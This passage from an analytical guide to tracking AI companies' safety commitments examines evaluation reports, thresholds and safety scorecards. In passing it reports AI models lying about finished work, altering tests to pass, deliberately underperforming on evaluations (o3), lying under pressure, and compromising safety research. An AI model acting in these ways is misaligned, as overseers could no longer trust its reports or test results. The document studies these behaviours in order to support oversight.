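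Mowshowitz thinks the possible fines are too small to matter to OpenAI. He also worries that SB 53 punishes the company for making good commitments and being honest about not meeting them. The marks in this case support this worry. The misalignment safeguards count as "contradicted" only because OpenAI admitted that its monitoring was inadequate. If it had left out that admission, the worst mark a tracker could have given was "absent" or "stated without evidence". Trackers should therefore be careful not to rate silence above an admission.

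### xAI's numerical limit

xAI's framework of August 2025 includes a rule that needs much less interpretation. According to Gallagher, xAI cannot deploy a model that lies more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. The test first establishes what a model believes, then puts it under pressure to say something else and records whether it lies.

A week after publishing the framework, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a MASK score of 71.9%. A tracker needs only the framework's limit, the score and the fact that xAI released the model. It marks the commitment "contradicted" unless the limit did not apply.

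xAI said that it did not apply, because the model was designed for coding. There is some sense in this, since MASK is about what a model tells people, and a coding model spends most of its time writing code. But coding models also report on their own work. One developer whom Mowshowitz quotes complained that GPT-5.3-Codex, like all other models, would "lie about finishing work" and change tests to make them pass. Gallagher argues that the danger of losing control is, if anything, greater with models that act on their own, as coding models increasingly do.

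More importantly, a tracker needs to check whether xAI wrote the exception into its framework before the release. The rule, as Gallagher describes it, covers any model and has no exception for coding. If the framework has none either, xAI added the exception after its model failed the test, and the entry should be "contradicted; company says coding models are exempt".

xAI later released another model, Grok 4.1 Thinking. Gallagher gives its "honesty rate" as 49% and describes this as slightly under the limit. That can't be right as written, because the limit applies to lying. If the model was honest 49% of the time and lied the rest of the time, it lied 51% of the time, which is over the limit. If the test counts evasive answers separately, an honesty rate alone doesn't show how often the model lied. Her comparison makes sense only if 49% is the dishonesty rate, so "honesty" is almost certainly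 a slip. A tracker should copy both the number and its label from xAI's model card, because swapping the two rates here would turn a pass into a breach.

Even as a dishonesty rate, 49% is too close to the 50% limit to show reliably whether the model is under it. If a test has 1,000 independent questions and a model lies on about half of them, the standard error is the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,000, or about 1.6 percentage points. A model that scored 49% could easily score 51% on another set of similar questions. A score of 71.9% is almost 22 points over the limit, so this doubt doesn't apply to it.

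### Numbers and words

xAI's limit did not stop it from releasing Grok Code Fast 1, but it made the problem visible to anyone who could compare two numbers. All xAI could dispute was whether the rule covered the model. In OpenAI's case, careful readers of the same document disagreed about what it required, and OpenAI could say that it had complied while its critics said that it had broken the law.

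In its framework, OpenAI describes "indicative thresholds", which are test scores it chooses in advance as signs that a model may have reached a dangerous level, but it does not list them there. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 77.3% on TerminalBench 2.0, up from 64% for its predecessor. Because OpenAI did not publish a threshold for long-range autonomy, outsiders cannot tell whether that score is reassuring or use it to check the company's claim about the model.

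A company can meet a numerical limit without making its model any safer, by choosing an easy test or training the model to do well on it. A score of 49% against a limit of 50% could mean that xAI made the model more honest, that it worked on the test until the model passed, or that it was lucky. Some dangers are also hard to measure with one score, which is a fair reason to describe a threshold in words.

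But those words can leave even a company's critics unsure. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity can require a model to find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected systems. Johnston thought the models that broke into Hugging Face had reached Critical on a plain reading. But he conceded that "of all severity levels" left room for dispute, because it was unclear whether the flaws they exploited were severe enough.

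When a policy describes a threshold only in words, a tracker can publish its interpretation of it before the next release, along with the evidence it would accept. The company can then object before anyone knows the results, and neither side can easily change its interpretation to suit them.

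## Checking whether the reported test results support the safety claim

A system card can include everything the company's policy requires and still not show that the model is below a threshold. The model may have scored high on the capability tests, or the testers may not have tried hard enough to find out what it could do. OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy had a related weakness, because it relied on substitute tests with no published threshold.

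To check such a claim, a tracker asks four questions:

1. What exactly does the company claim?
2. Which results does it offer in support?
3. What result would have changed its conclusion?
4. Did the testers bring out the model's best performance?

Companies make several kinds of safety claim, and each needs different evidence. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) distinguishes, among others, claims that a model has not crossed a threshold and claims that its safeguards are adequate. A low score on a hacking test can support the claim that a model is below a threshold, but it is not evidence that the safeguards work.

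The third question is usually the hardest to answer from a system card. To rule out a dangerous ability, a company needs to show that its model fails a test that any model with that ability would pass. Anthropic used this reasoning for one group of hacking tests. In a passage Stein-Perlman quotes in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, it wrote that consistent success was "likely a minimum requirement for models to meaningfully assist in cyber operations", because real systems are harder to break into.

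A model that fails those tests probably can't help much with a real attack. If it passes, the model may be dangerous or the tests may be too easy, so the company can no longer use them as evidence that the model is safe.

### The June 2025 findings

Stein-Perlman published that post in June 2025, while he was building his second site, AI Safety Claims Analysis. He read reports by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and concluded that most did not support the companies' claims. His findings cover models from that spring. The table shows what he found on biological weapons.

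| Model | Claim | Results offered | What would change the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | Close to the High threshold but below it | Four tests, three of them with scores for human experts | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro | Lacks dangerous abilities | Six multiple-choice tests, without scores for human experts | Not stated |
| Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 | Below the level that requires stronger safeguards | Several tests, many with a threshold | Thresholds given, but most not explained |

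OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to give novices meaningful help with known biological threats. It did not explain how it knew that o3 was just below that line and not just above it. Stein-Perlman wrote that the model matched or substantially outperformed experts on three of the four tests. The figures in OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card* are more mixed:

- **Virology troubleshooting:** o3 scored above the human average of 40%.
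- **Laboratory protocols:** Every version of o3 scored below the experts' consensus score of 54%. Only one version, which could browse the web and had no training to refuse requests, beat the median expert's 42%.
- **Tacit knowledge,** the know-how people usually pick up by working in a laboratory: o3 beat the 63% that marked the top fifth of experts, but not their consensus score of 80%.

OpenAI wrote that scores were reaching saturation on the fourth test, which covers the stages of creating a biological threat. A test is saturated when models do so well that their scores no longer distinguish between them.

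The High threshold concerns help for novices, and a model can know less than a panel of experts and still be very useful to a novice. So o3's failure to reach the experts' consensus scores would have been a weak argument that it was below the threshold, and OpenAI didn't make that argument. Stein-Perlman overstated o3's results, but his main criticism was right.

Google DeepMind based its conclusion on a different kind of evidence. It wrote that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not "consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages", and mentioned open-ended testing by people trying to get dangerous help. But it published only the multiple-choice scores, which it compared with those of older Gemini models. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, added the experts' scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro had beaten the experts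 on three tests and was roughly level with them on the other three. (On the virology test the comparison flatters the model, because the experts took a harder version.)

The researchers found the experts' scores in published papers, so a tracker can often find them without the company's help. An earlier post, *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, did the same for o1-preview. OpenAI had reported that the final model scored 81% but gave no human score for comparison. The test's creators had reported that experts using Google scored about 79%.

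Anthropic believed that Claude Opus 4 might have dangerous biological abilities and that the smaller Sonnet 4 did not. It published thresholds for many of its tests, but mostly didn't explain what they meant or which tests its conclusion depended on. Stein-Perlman called two of the thresholds "absurd". Anthropic also repeatedly pointed out that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, but this doesn't show that Sonnet 4 was safe.

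He found another problem by reading an older card. When Anthropic released Sonnet 3.7, it wrote that one of its biology tests was saturated and that it no longer considered the test valid for ruling out danger. It later reported that the Claude 4 models were below the threshold on that test and didn't mention its earlier doubts.

One reader of *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* defended Anthropic's high thresholds. The tests don't require a model to remember things over a long project or learn as it works, so a model may do much better on them than in real life, which is a good reason to set a high threshold. But the reader could not see why Anthropic had then treated one model as possibly dangerous and the other as safe, and agreed that the company should have explained its reasoning.

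The claims about hacking had similar gaps. OpenAI wrote that o3 was unable to "sufficiently succeed" in professional-level challenges. o3 had solved 59% of them when given 12 attempts at each, and OpenAI did not publish what score would have been sufficient. Anthropic said only that Opus 4's results on three simulated networks were "generally higher" than those of Sonnet 3.7, which had already passed two of the three. Stein-Perlman thought Google DeepMind's scores were low enough to suggest that its models were safe, although the company also gave no threshold.

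### Bringing out the model's best performance

Low scores support a safety claim only if the testers tried hard to get high ones. A model may do badly because the testers didn't give it the right tools, or because it stopped too early or answered in the wrong format. Real-world users can fix all of these problems.

Meta is the clearest example of a company whose test results didn't support its safety claim. It ran hacking tests and concluded from the low scores that its models were far from dangerous. When other researchers reran the tests and let the model reason step by step and use tools, its score on one set of tests rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman doesn't think the model was dangerous, but Meta's tests hadn't shown that it was safe.

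Another of his examples involves RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that take human engineers several hours each. These are the scores on the same subset of tasks:

| Tester | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sonnet 3.7 | 0.24 |
| Anthropic | Sonnet 3.6 | 0.21 |
| METR | Sonnet 3.6 | 0.51 |

In Anthropic's tests, the newer model scored only 0.03 higher than the older one. METR's score for the same older model was 0.30 higher than Anthropic's, a difference ten times as large. Anthropic noted that its scores were "not directly comparable" with METR's. Stein-Perlman assumed this was because Anthropic had done less to bring out the model's abilities, though he accepted that there might be a good reason. The scores alone don't show whether he was right, since the two organisations may also have calculated them differently. But when two testers' scores for the same model differ this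 much, a low score from either is weak evidence that the model lacks an ability.

Stein-Perlman described these examples as "cherry-picked", because companies publish too little about their methods for anyone to compare them systematically. The examples show that companies can badly underestimate a model, but not how often they do.

A model may also deliberately do worse on a test than it could. Apollo Research, one of the outside groups that tested o3, found that o3 sometimes did this when a lower score helped it pursue a goal. Giving a model more attempts or better tools won't necessarily prevent this.

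In the same card, as in its framework, OpenAI treats its test results as a lower bound. A lower bound above the threshold means the model has crossed it, but if the bound is below, the company still has to explain why the model's best performance would not be much higher. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is more pessimistic and concludes that current tests in general are "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability".

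### Several attempts at the same task

The number of attempts can change a score as much as the choice of tools. If a model has a probability p of succeeding at a task, and its attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds at a task on 10% of attempts has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.9^10). A company would therefore report 10% or 65% for the same model, depending on whether it allows one attempt or ten.

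Google DeepMind's score on its only test of AI research ability changed even more, from about 0.15 when first reported to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it with several attempts. The formula doesn't apply directly because these are scores, not success rates.

A tracker can't use the formula to convert a company's average score either. Suppose a model solves an average of one out of ten tasks on its first attempt. If it has a 10% chance on every task, it will solve about six or seven of them when given ten attempts at each. But if it always solves one task and never solves the other nine, it will still solve only one. Companies need to publish either the scores for both one and ten attempts or the success rate for each task.

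Counting the best of several attempts is fair only if the user can tell which one worked. A hacker usually knows at once, because an attack either gets into the system or doesn't. A novice with ten laboratory protocols may have no idea which one is right, and trying each takes time and materials.

A tracker needs to check how many attempts the model was allowed on each test, because the number can differ between tests run by the same company. Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries, reasoning that a model with a 10% success rate "can likely be easily improved". Stein-Perlman agreed, and criticised Anthropic and OpenAI for later allowing only one attempt on AI research tasks. OpenAI was already allowing 12 attempts on its hacking challenges.

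### Comparing reports with a standard

Stein-Perlman chose the examples he thought most important. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti worked more systematically, checking three reports against *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities. It has 28 criteria in six categories. For example, a report should give the number of questions, describe how the testers brought out the model's abilities, and state which results would have led to a different conclusion.

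The reports covered o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and were among the most detailed available in spring 2025. For most tests, two of the three researchers separately judged whether the report met each criterion fully, partly or not at all. All three then met to settle disagreements. Before finalising their judgements, they sent them to the companies and considered any objections.

Of the 23 criteria in the summary, eight were fully satisfied by at least one report, and another eight were only partly satisfied by any report. No report satisfied the other seven, even partly. The results for individual tests were much worse. OpenAI at least partly satisfied 11 of 20 applicable criteria for its laboratory protocol test, but only 8 of 22 for its long questions on biological threats. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19.

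The seven unmet criteria include two of the tracker's four questions. No company fully described how it had brought out the model's abilities, and none stated concretely what evidence would have changed its conclusion. None gave an example test question. Anthropic, for instance, reported results on 33 private questions about biological weapons, but readers couldn't tell whether these required simple facts or complicated planning.

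Reed and colleagues also show how a test's format can hide progress. OpenAI used a version of a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that created the test, later used a harder version that required the model to identify every correct answer. o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Someone who read only the system card would have thought that o3 was no better than o1 at answering these questions.

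The researchers applied a standard they helped write, STREAM, and they accept that others might score some criteria differently. STREAM covers only benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. It leaves out open-ended testing by experts, although Google DeepMind cited such testing as a reason for its conclusion about Gemini. A high score would not show that a test was good, because a company can describe a poor test thoroughly.

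*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in a broader survey of 20 reports from 2023 to 2025. It scored the background they gave about each test from 0 (none) to 2 (comprehensive). The average was 1.25 for explaining what the testers examined, but only 0.35 for describing the testers' access and resources, which strongly affect how much of a model's ability they can find.

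### System cards in 2026

The main claim about biology changed within months of Stein-Perlman's analysis. He reports in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* that by August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all said their most powerful models might have dangerous biological abilities. Their safety case for those models depended on whether safeguards could stop people from misusing or stealing the models. Trackers still need the four questions because companies also claim that these models are below the next threshold up.

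System cards have become much longer. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the card Anthropic published for those two models in June 2026, has 319 pages. The Future of Life Institute's summaries of the newer cards, based on evidence available by early June 2026, suggest that some of the 2025 criticisms no longer apply. Meta gave its models tools and reported hacking results for 1 to 30 attempts. Google explained that it thought Gemini 3.1 Pro was below its biological threshold because the model's instructions for critical stages were not novel, complete or detailed enough. OpenAI compared GPT-5.5 with numerical thresholds it had set in advance.

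The testing has other gaps. OpenAI still allowed GPT-5.5 only one attempt on at least one test of AI research ability. In a human uplift trial, researchers compare how well people do a task with and without the model's help, which is the most direct way to test whether a model has crossed a threshold about helping novices. The institute found that none of the nine companies it graded had run one on its flagship model, though Anthropic had run two on its previous model, Opus 4.6. It also found no company that had commissioned outside experts to check its internal tests and how it interpreted them.

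The institute's review also warns that using more computing power doesn't necessarily elicit a model's best performance. In Google's hacking tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro did significantly worse in Deep Think mode than without it.

Trackers can also find it harder to tell what evidence would change a company's conclusion. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic's policy used to specify which tests would show that a model had passed a biological threshold. By version 3.2, the policy no longer did. In the card for Opus 4.7, Anthropic wrote that for its lower threshold "it is hard to be confident regarding whether a model passes". It applied strong safeguards anyway, so this uncertainty did little harm.

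The higher threshold is more of a problem. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.7 was below it, but admitted that on a very literal reading of the threshold, "many models already" gave the kind of help it describes. Anthropic rejected that reading because it didn't match the risks the policy was meant to address, and said it would probably revise the wording. Anthropic was candid about this, but it judged the model against a threshold it had not yet written down, so outsiders can't check its conclusion.

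Sometimes there is no safety claim to check a test result against. In a simulated attack on a company network, Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in six of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as High in cybersecurity. Anterola and colleagues point out that Anthropic's voluntary policy had no threshold for hacking, so Mythos Preview's stronger result triggered nothing under it. A tracker should record the result and note that there was no threshold.

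Longer cards also give companies more room to put bad news where few people will see it. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian institute Simula, compares that card with four earlier ones and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Anthropic reported in the card that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research in a British government test, but put this beneath what the Simula researchers call a reassuring headline. The researchers found similar problems in OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5, and they credit Anthropic with giving more information than its competitors on some subjects.

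Simula also found that outsiders could not reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest results, because those results depended on private tests, large computing budgets or settings unavailable to customers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* argues that Fable 5's safeguards also made it impossible to measure the public model's abilities directly. An outside group might therefore be unable to redo a company's tests the way researchers once redid Meta's.

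Outside evaluators with early access can help by publishing their own results. SecureBio, for example, has compared an unreleased OpenAI model with human experts, though it warns that the experts often answered only some of the questions.

### Reasons for leaving things out

Companies have some good reasons to publish less than trackers want. An example question about biological weapons might help an attacker, and it might also end up in the training data of a later model, which would then be able to repeat the answer. Details of how testers got a model to perform at its best can help attackers or competitors.

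Reed and colleagues suggest ways around this. A company can publish a single question with the pathogen's name removed, as OpenAI has done. It can also show the full details of its methods to an independent third party, who then confirms publicly that the testing followed good practice. These reasons also don't explain why a company would leave out the experts' scores when they are already public.

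Another defence is that no single score can settle whether a model is dangerous. OpenAI says in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that expert input informs its assessments, and admits that they rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a biological weapon. This is a fair description of the problem, but experts can still say which assumptions they made and what would have worried them. Readers need that information to tell whether the experts judged carefully or just reached a convenient conclusion.

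Disclosure also takes time, and companies sometimes test models under severe time pressure before a release. Stein-Perlman thought it should be easy for companies to publish their results, explain their interpretation and say what would change their minds. He accepted that better testing and real accountability would take more resources. Reed and colleagues propose that companies announce in advance which results would suggest a substantially higher risk than they expect. The list would not be binding, and a company could revise it as it learned more.

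## Turning findings into scores

After checking dozens of promises, a tracker may want to give each company a single score. Wang and colleagues cite a study suggesting that such scores can be useful. The study used interviews with people from 11 companies and 14 civil society groups to examine an index that had rated technology companies on their users' rights since 2015. The index had given campaigners newsworthy information that was easy to understand.

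Every score depends partly on the scorer's choices. The scorer decides which items to include, how much weight to give each one, how much credit a company earns for keeping part of a promise, and how to score a company that has published nothing on the subject. The scorer also chooses whether to measure companies against their own promises or against what the scorer thinks they ought to do.

### AI Lab Watch's weights

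On AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman measured companies against his own view of what they should do, whether or not they had promised to do it. He grouped the actions he wanted into seven categories, and weighted each by its current importance for safety and by how much his criteria could reveal about it. A surviving copy of the scorecard, up to date as of 13 July 2025, gives these results for the top three companies:

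| Category | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% |
| Preventing scheming | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% |
| Preventing misuse | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% |
| Preparing for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% |
| Sharing information about risks | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% |
| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% |
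| **Overall** | | **27%** | **21%** | **17%** |

A scheming model pretends to share its developers' aims while evading safety measures to gain power. Extreme security means protecting models even from the world's most capable hacking organisations.

The overall score is the sum of each category score multiplied by its weight. For Anthropic:

(0.27 × 44) + (0.21 × 3) + (0.14 × 68) + (0.12 × 12) + (0.12 × 3) + (0.08 × 35) + (0.06 × 14) = 27.47

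If all seven categories had equal weight, Anthropic would score 25.6%, Google DeepMind 20.1% and OpenAI 15.4%, so the order would stay the same. Anthropic would also stay ahead under most other weightings. Google DeepMind did better than Anthropic only on scheming, security and planning. These three categories make up 39% of the weight, and they would have to make up about 73% for Google DeepMind to catch up.

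Google DeepMind's second place is less secure. OpenAI would tie with it if sharing information about risks counted for 23% of the score instead of 8%, with the other weights reduced in proportion. Someone who cared most about what outsiders can learn could reasonably choose that weight.

A heavily weighted category may also have little effect on the ranking if companies score similarly on it. Scheming has the second-largest weight, but all seven companies scored between 2% and 8% on it, so it can create a gap of at most 1.3 points between two companies' overall scores. Safety research has two-thirds of that weight, but its scores range from 0% to 68%, so it can create a gap of up to 9.5 points.

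Stein-Perlman wrote on the site that he endorsed "the words more than the numbers" and that the scores and weights were "largely judgment calls". When he announced this version of the scorecard in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, a reader asked why the site then had so many numbers. He replied that they were "much better than nothing" and much better than any existing substitute. His defence is reasonable because readers could click on any score for details. By the time he stopped maintaining the site that September, no score in the five most heavily weighted categories had changed by more than five points.

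### The Seoul tracker's grades

For the Midas Project's Seoul tracker, Johnston graded both the quality of each company's commitments as written and, where he had evidence, how well the company had carried them out. He first posted the tracker on 10 February 2025, nine days before the official announcement.

Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six of the sixteen companies got an F. Ten companies had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise, so at least four of them avoided an F. The other six had fulfilled every part but got a B- at best. A reader therefore can't tell from a middling grade whether a company kept its promise.

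The Midas Project gave low grades to companies that had complied because it found the risk thresholds vague and incomplete across all the companies. A company can publish a framework on time without committing to much. But a tracker that judges both compliance and quality should report them separately, with a yes or no for whether the company kept its promise and a grade for its framework.

In *tylerjohnston's Shortform*, a series of short forum posts, Johnston told readers not to "take the grades too seriously" and called them "one opinionated take". The press release announcing the results did not repeat the warning.

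### Thirty yes-or-no questions

Wang and colleagues tried to leave less room for opinion by scoring companies only on what they had promised the White House. They took the wording of their 30 yes-or-no questions, or indicators, directly from the commitments and gave a company one point for each yes. They gathered each company's main documents, used an AI search tool to look for more, and read what it found. They did not count leaks, press reports or outside analysis as evidence.

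OpenAI came first with 25 out of 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic with 24, Google with 23 and Microsoft with 22. Apple came last with 4 points (13%), but it had signed only five months before the cutoff at the end of 2024. In the published version, Wang and colleagues give the average as 54% in the abstract and 53.3% in the results. The 53.3% figure matches the individual scores, which total 256 out of 480 points.

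| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarking and similar marks | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Sharing information | 4 | 53% |
| Testing by red teams | 3 | 35% |
| Helping with society's problems | 3 | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 3 | 23% |

Every indicator counts equally, so commitments with more indicators contribute more to the total score. Public reporting has seven indicators and makes up 23% of the total, while rewarding outsiders has two and makes up 7%. These weights reflect how many separate actions the researchers found in each commitment, not how much the commitment matters for safety. When Wang and colleagues averaged the eight commitments equally instead, Microsoft overtook Google by 74% to 72%.

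Giving one point or none also hides how close a company came to earning the point. Salesforce had run 19 internal red-teaming exercises but got no point for them, because it hadn't shown that they covered misuse, risks to society and national security. Wang and colleagues accept that this kind of scoring loses information, but they argue that narrow questions make scoring less subjective.

The researchers were more generous when a company's actions conflicted with each other. They gave credit for constructive steps and subtracted nothing for contradictory ones. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, even though the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

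### Promises that don't apply

Some White House commitments made little sense for some of the companies that signed them. Anthropic, for example, does not make models that produce images or audio, so Wang and colleagues gave it all four watermarking points by default. Without those four indicators, Anthropic would have 20 points out of 26, or 76.9%. Google, which does make such models, has 76.7% on the full list, so Anthropic's lead comes almost entirely from a commitment that did not apply to it.

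The same rule explains why Wang and colleagues report two different averages for protecting model weights, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results. The difference is due to Palantir, a data-analysis company that, as far as the researchers know, does not develop frontier models. In the detailed scores, Palantir gets three out of three points by default, which brings the total for all companies to 11 out of a possible 48, or 22.9%. But the paper's introduction lists Palantir among the 11 companies with 0%, and without its three points the total is 8 out of 48, or 16.7%.

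Palantir was the only company with full marks, and it would be better to leave it out, which gives 8 out of 45, or 17.8%. Of the remaining companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, with two points each. The 17.8% figure, like the other two, supports the finding that companies had published very little about how they protect their weights.

### How silence counts

Wang and colleagues gave no point when they couldn't find enough public evidence. Only the commitment on public reporting requires companies to publish anything, so a company could fulfill the other seven privately and still score badly. The researchers acknowledge this but defend the rule on the grounds that the companies made high-profile public promises and had said they supported transparency. They also consider it fair because companies control their own scores by deciding what to publish.

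Their third argument is that companies can usually disclose something without harming themselves. Even on protecting model weights, where secrecy is easiest to justify, at least one company had published enough to earn any given point.

The main objection is that people will take a low score as a sign of broken promises when the company may only have said little. Companies may keep quiet about security to avoid helping thieves, and they may have no right to reveal what they have shared with a government or another company. For example, to earn the point for sharing information with governments, a company needed public evidence that it was sharing non-public information. OpenAI and Anthropic earned it for their agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, but a company that briefed officials privately would not have earned it.

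Adobe is a good example of how much the rule can matter. Its 30 indicators fall into three groups:

- 11 that it met;
- 9 on which the researchers discussed something Adobe had done but judged it insufficient;
- 10 on which they found no relevant evidence.

Adobe's score is therefore 11 out of 30, or 37%. Three of the ten blanks concern public reporting, where publishing nothing breaks the promise. The other seven concern things Adobe might do without telling anyone, such as guarding against insider threats. If those seven didn't count, its score would be 11 out of 23, or 48%. If Adobe was doing all seven, it would deserve 18 out of 30, or 60%.

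The objection is a good reason to publish the three groups along with the total, though it does not make the 37% wrong. Wang and colleagues released a justification for every score, so readers can separate the groups themselves, but few people who see only the percentage will do so.

### The Future of Life Institute's panel

For its Summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute tried to limit the effect of companies' silence on their scores. It left out some subjects on which companies disclose very little, such as spending on protecting model weights. It also sent nine companies a 35-question survey, which five answered. The institute concedes that it still has difficulty telling poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful.

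The institute collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, and a panel of seven outside experts gave each company a letter grade in each area they reviewed. The experts could weight the indicators as they chose. The institute converted the letters to numbers from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, averaged the experts' grades in each area, and then averaged the six area scores. Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+, and Mistral came last with 0.33, an F.

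Some indicators concern commitments companies have made, including the Seoul commitments. Others reflect what the institute thinks companies should do, such as completing the institute's own survey or endorsing an October 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. A company that does neither may deserve criticism, but not for breaking a commitment.

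Axios noted that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risks and that several of the panel's members share its concerns. A panel with different views might have given other indicators more weight, though that doesn't make this panel's grades wrong.

Mistral objected that the institute's approach penalises companies that release their models' weights, whose customers can add whatever safety controls they need. This is a fair complaint about some indicators. One covers measures to stop people from removing a model's safeguards through fine-tuning, and preventing this is much harder once anyone can download the model. But Mistral also got an F for its safety framework. As a Seoul signatory, it had promised to publish one, and it could have done so without changing how it releases its models.

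### Why OpenAI scored both 83% and 17%

| | Wang and colleagues | AI Lab Watch | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence up to | December 2024 | July 2025 | June 2026 |
| Main yardstick | White House commitments | Stein-Perlman's view of what companies should do | The panel's judgement |
| Anthropic | 80% | 27% | 2.66 out of 4.3 |
| OpenAI | 83% | 17% | 2.28 out of 4.3 |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 77% | 21% | 2.01 out of 4.3 |

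OpenAI came first on one scorecard, third on another and second on the last. The scorecards' dates explain little of this variation. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) scored OpenAI above Google DeepMind, by 2.10 to 1.76, while Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch scorecard from the same month ranked Google DeepMind above OpenAI.

The gap between OpenAI's scores of 83% and 17% comes partly from the choice of items. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI points for watermarking, protecting children and supporting AI courses for teachers, because the companies had promised the White House they would do such things. Stein-Perlman focused on extreme risks and left these items out. Preventing scheming and preparing for extreme security make up a third of his total weight, and OpenAI scored 2% and 0% on them. Without those two categories, OpenAI's score would rise only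 to 25%.

Most of the gap therefore comes from how much a company had to do to get credit. Both scorecards cover the protection of model weights. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI two points out of three because it had described a secure research environment and access controls. Stein-Perlman wanted companies to be preparing to withstand the world's most capable attackers by the time AI greatly speeds up research, and he gave OpenAI 0%. A company can have ordinary access controls and still be unprepared for such an attack.

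The scores for testing show the same difference. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks for red-teaming, while Stein-Perlman gave it 32% for risk assessment. Wang and colleagues set a minimum standard because the White House text was too vague to support a stricter one. Their score of 83% therefore means that OpenAI had published evidence of some action on most of what it promised, while Stein-Perlman's 17% means that it had done little of what Stein-Perlman thinks the danger requires. The two scores are compatible, and neither measures how safe OpenAI is.

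### Agreement between scorers

Careful readers can score the same documents differently. Two members of Wang and colleagues' team separately scored all 480 items, giving a source and a quotation for each, and agreed on 363 of them, or 75.6%. The whole team then settled the other 117. There were about seven disputed items per company, while each of the top four companies is only one point ahead of the next. Their order could easily have been different, but the gap between OpenAI's 25 points and Apple's 4 is far too large to be explained by disagreement between scorers.

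Two people who scored at random would also agree fairly often. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If each scorer gave a point about 53% of the time, as in the final results, they would agree by chance on about 50% of the items. Kappa would then be (0.756 − 0.502) ÷ (1 − 0.502), or about 0.51, roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues call their agreement "substantial", but 0.51 is only "moderate" on the most commonly used scale for kappa. They attribute many of the disagreements to vague wording in the commitments.

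*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) is about scoring countries' policies, but its advice also suits trackers. It recommends measuring scorers' agreement before they discuss their differences, as Wang's team did. It also recommends testing a small gap in scores with other weights and other rules for missing data before treating it as meaningful.

The Future of Life Institute keeps individual experts' grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C means that everyone gave a C or that some gave an A and others an F. This makes small changes hard to interpret. The institute's winter *AI Safety Index Report* (2025) gave OpenAI a 2.31, a C+. In Summer 2026, OpenAI received a 2.28, a C, and the institute marked the grade with a downward arrow.

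If five experts graded each of the six areas, lowering one of OpenAI's grades by one step, usually 0.3 points, would reduce its overall score by 0.3 ÷ 5 ÷ 6, or 0.01. Three such changes among the 30 grades would account for the whole drop. The institute had also added two indicators and a panel member since the winter edition, so the arrow is very weak evidence that OpenAI had become less safe.

Agreement between scorecards can also be misleading, because they share evidence. The Future of Life Institute uses AI Lab Watch's record of the companies' safety research, to which it adds its own entries, and SaferAI's criteria and evidence on safety frameworks. If the institute and AI Lab Watch both rate a company's research highly, they may be relying on the same list of papers.

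### Credit for disclosure

Scores based on public documents favour companies that publish a lot. Wang and colleagues found that members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, compared with 41% for other companies. Membership itself could earn a company two points for sharing information, which explains part of the gap, but without those two indicators the gap would still be about 30 percentage points. The scores can't show whether the six members do more about safety than the others or just publish more about what they do.

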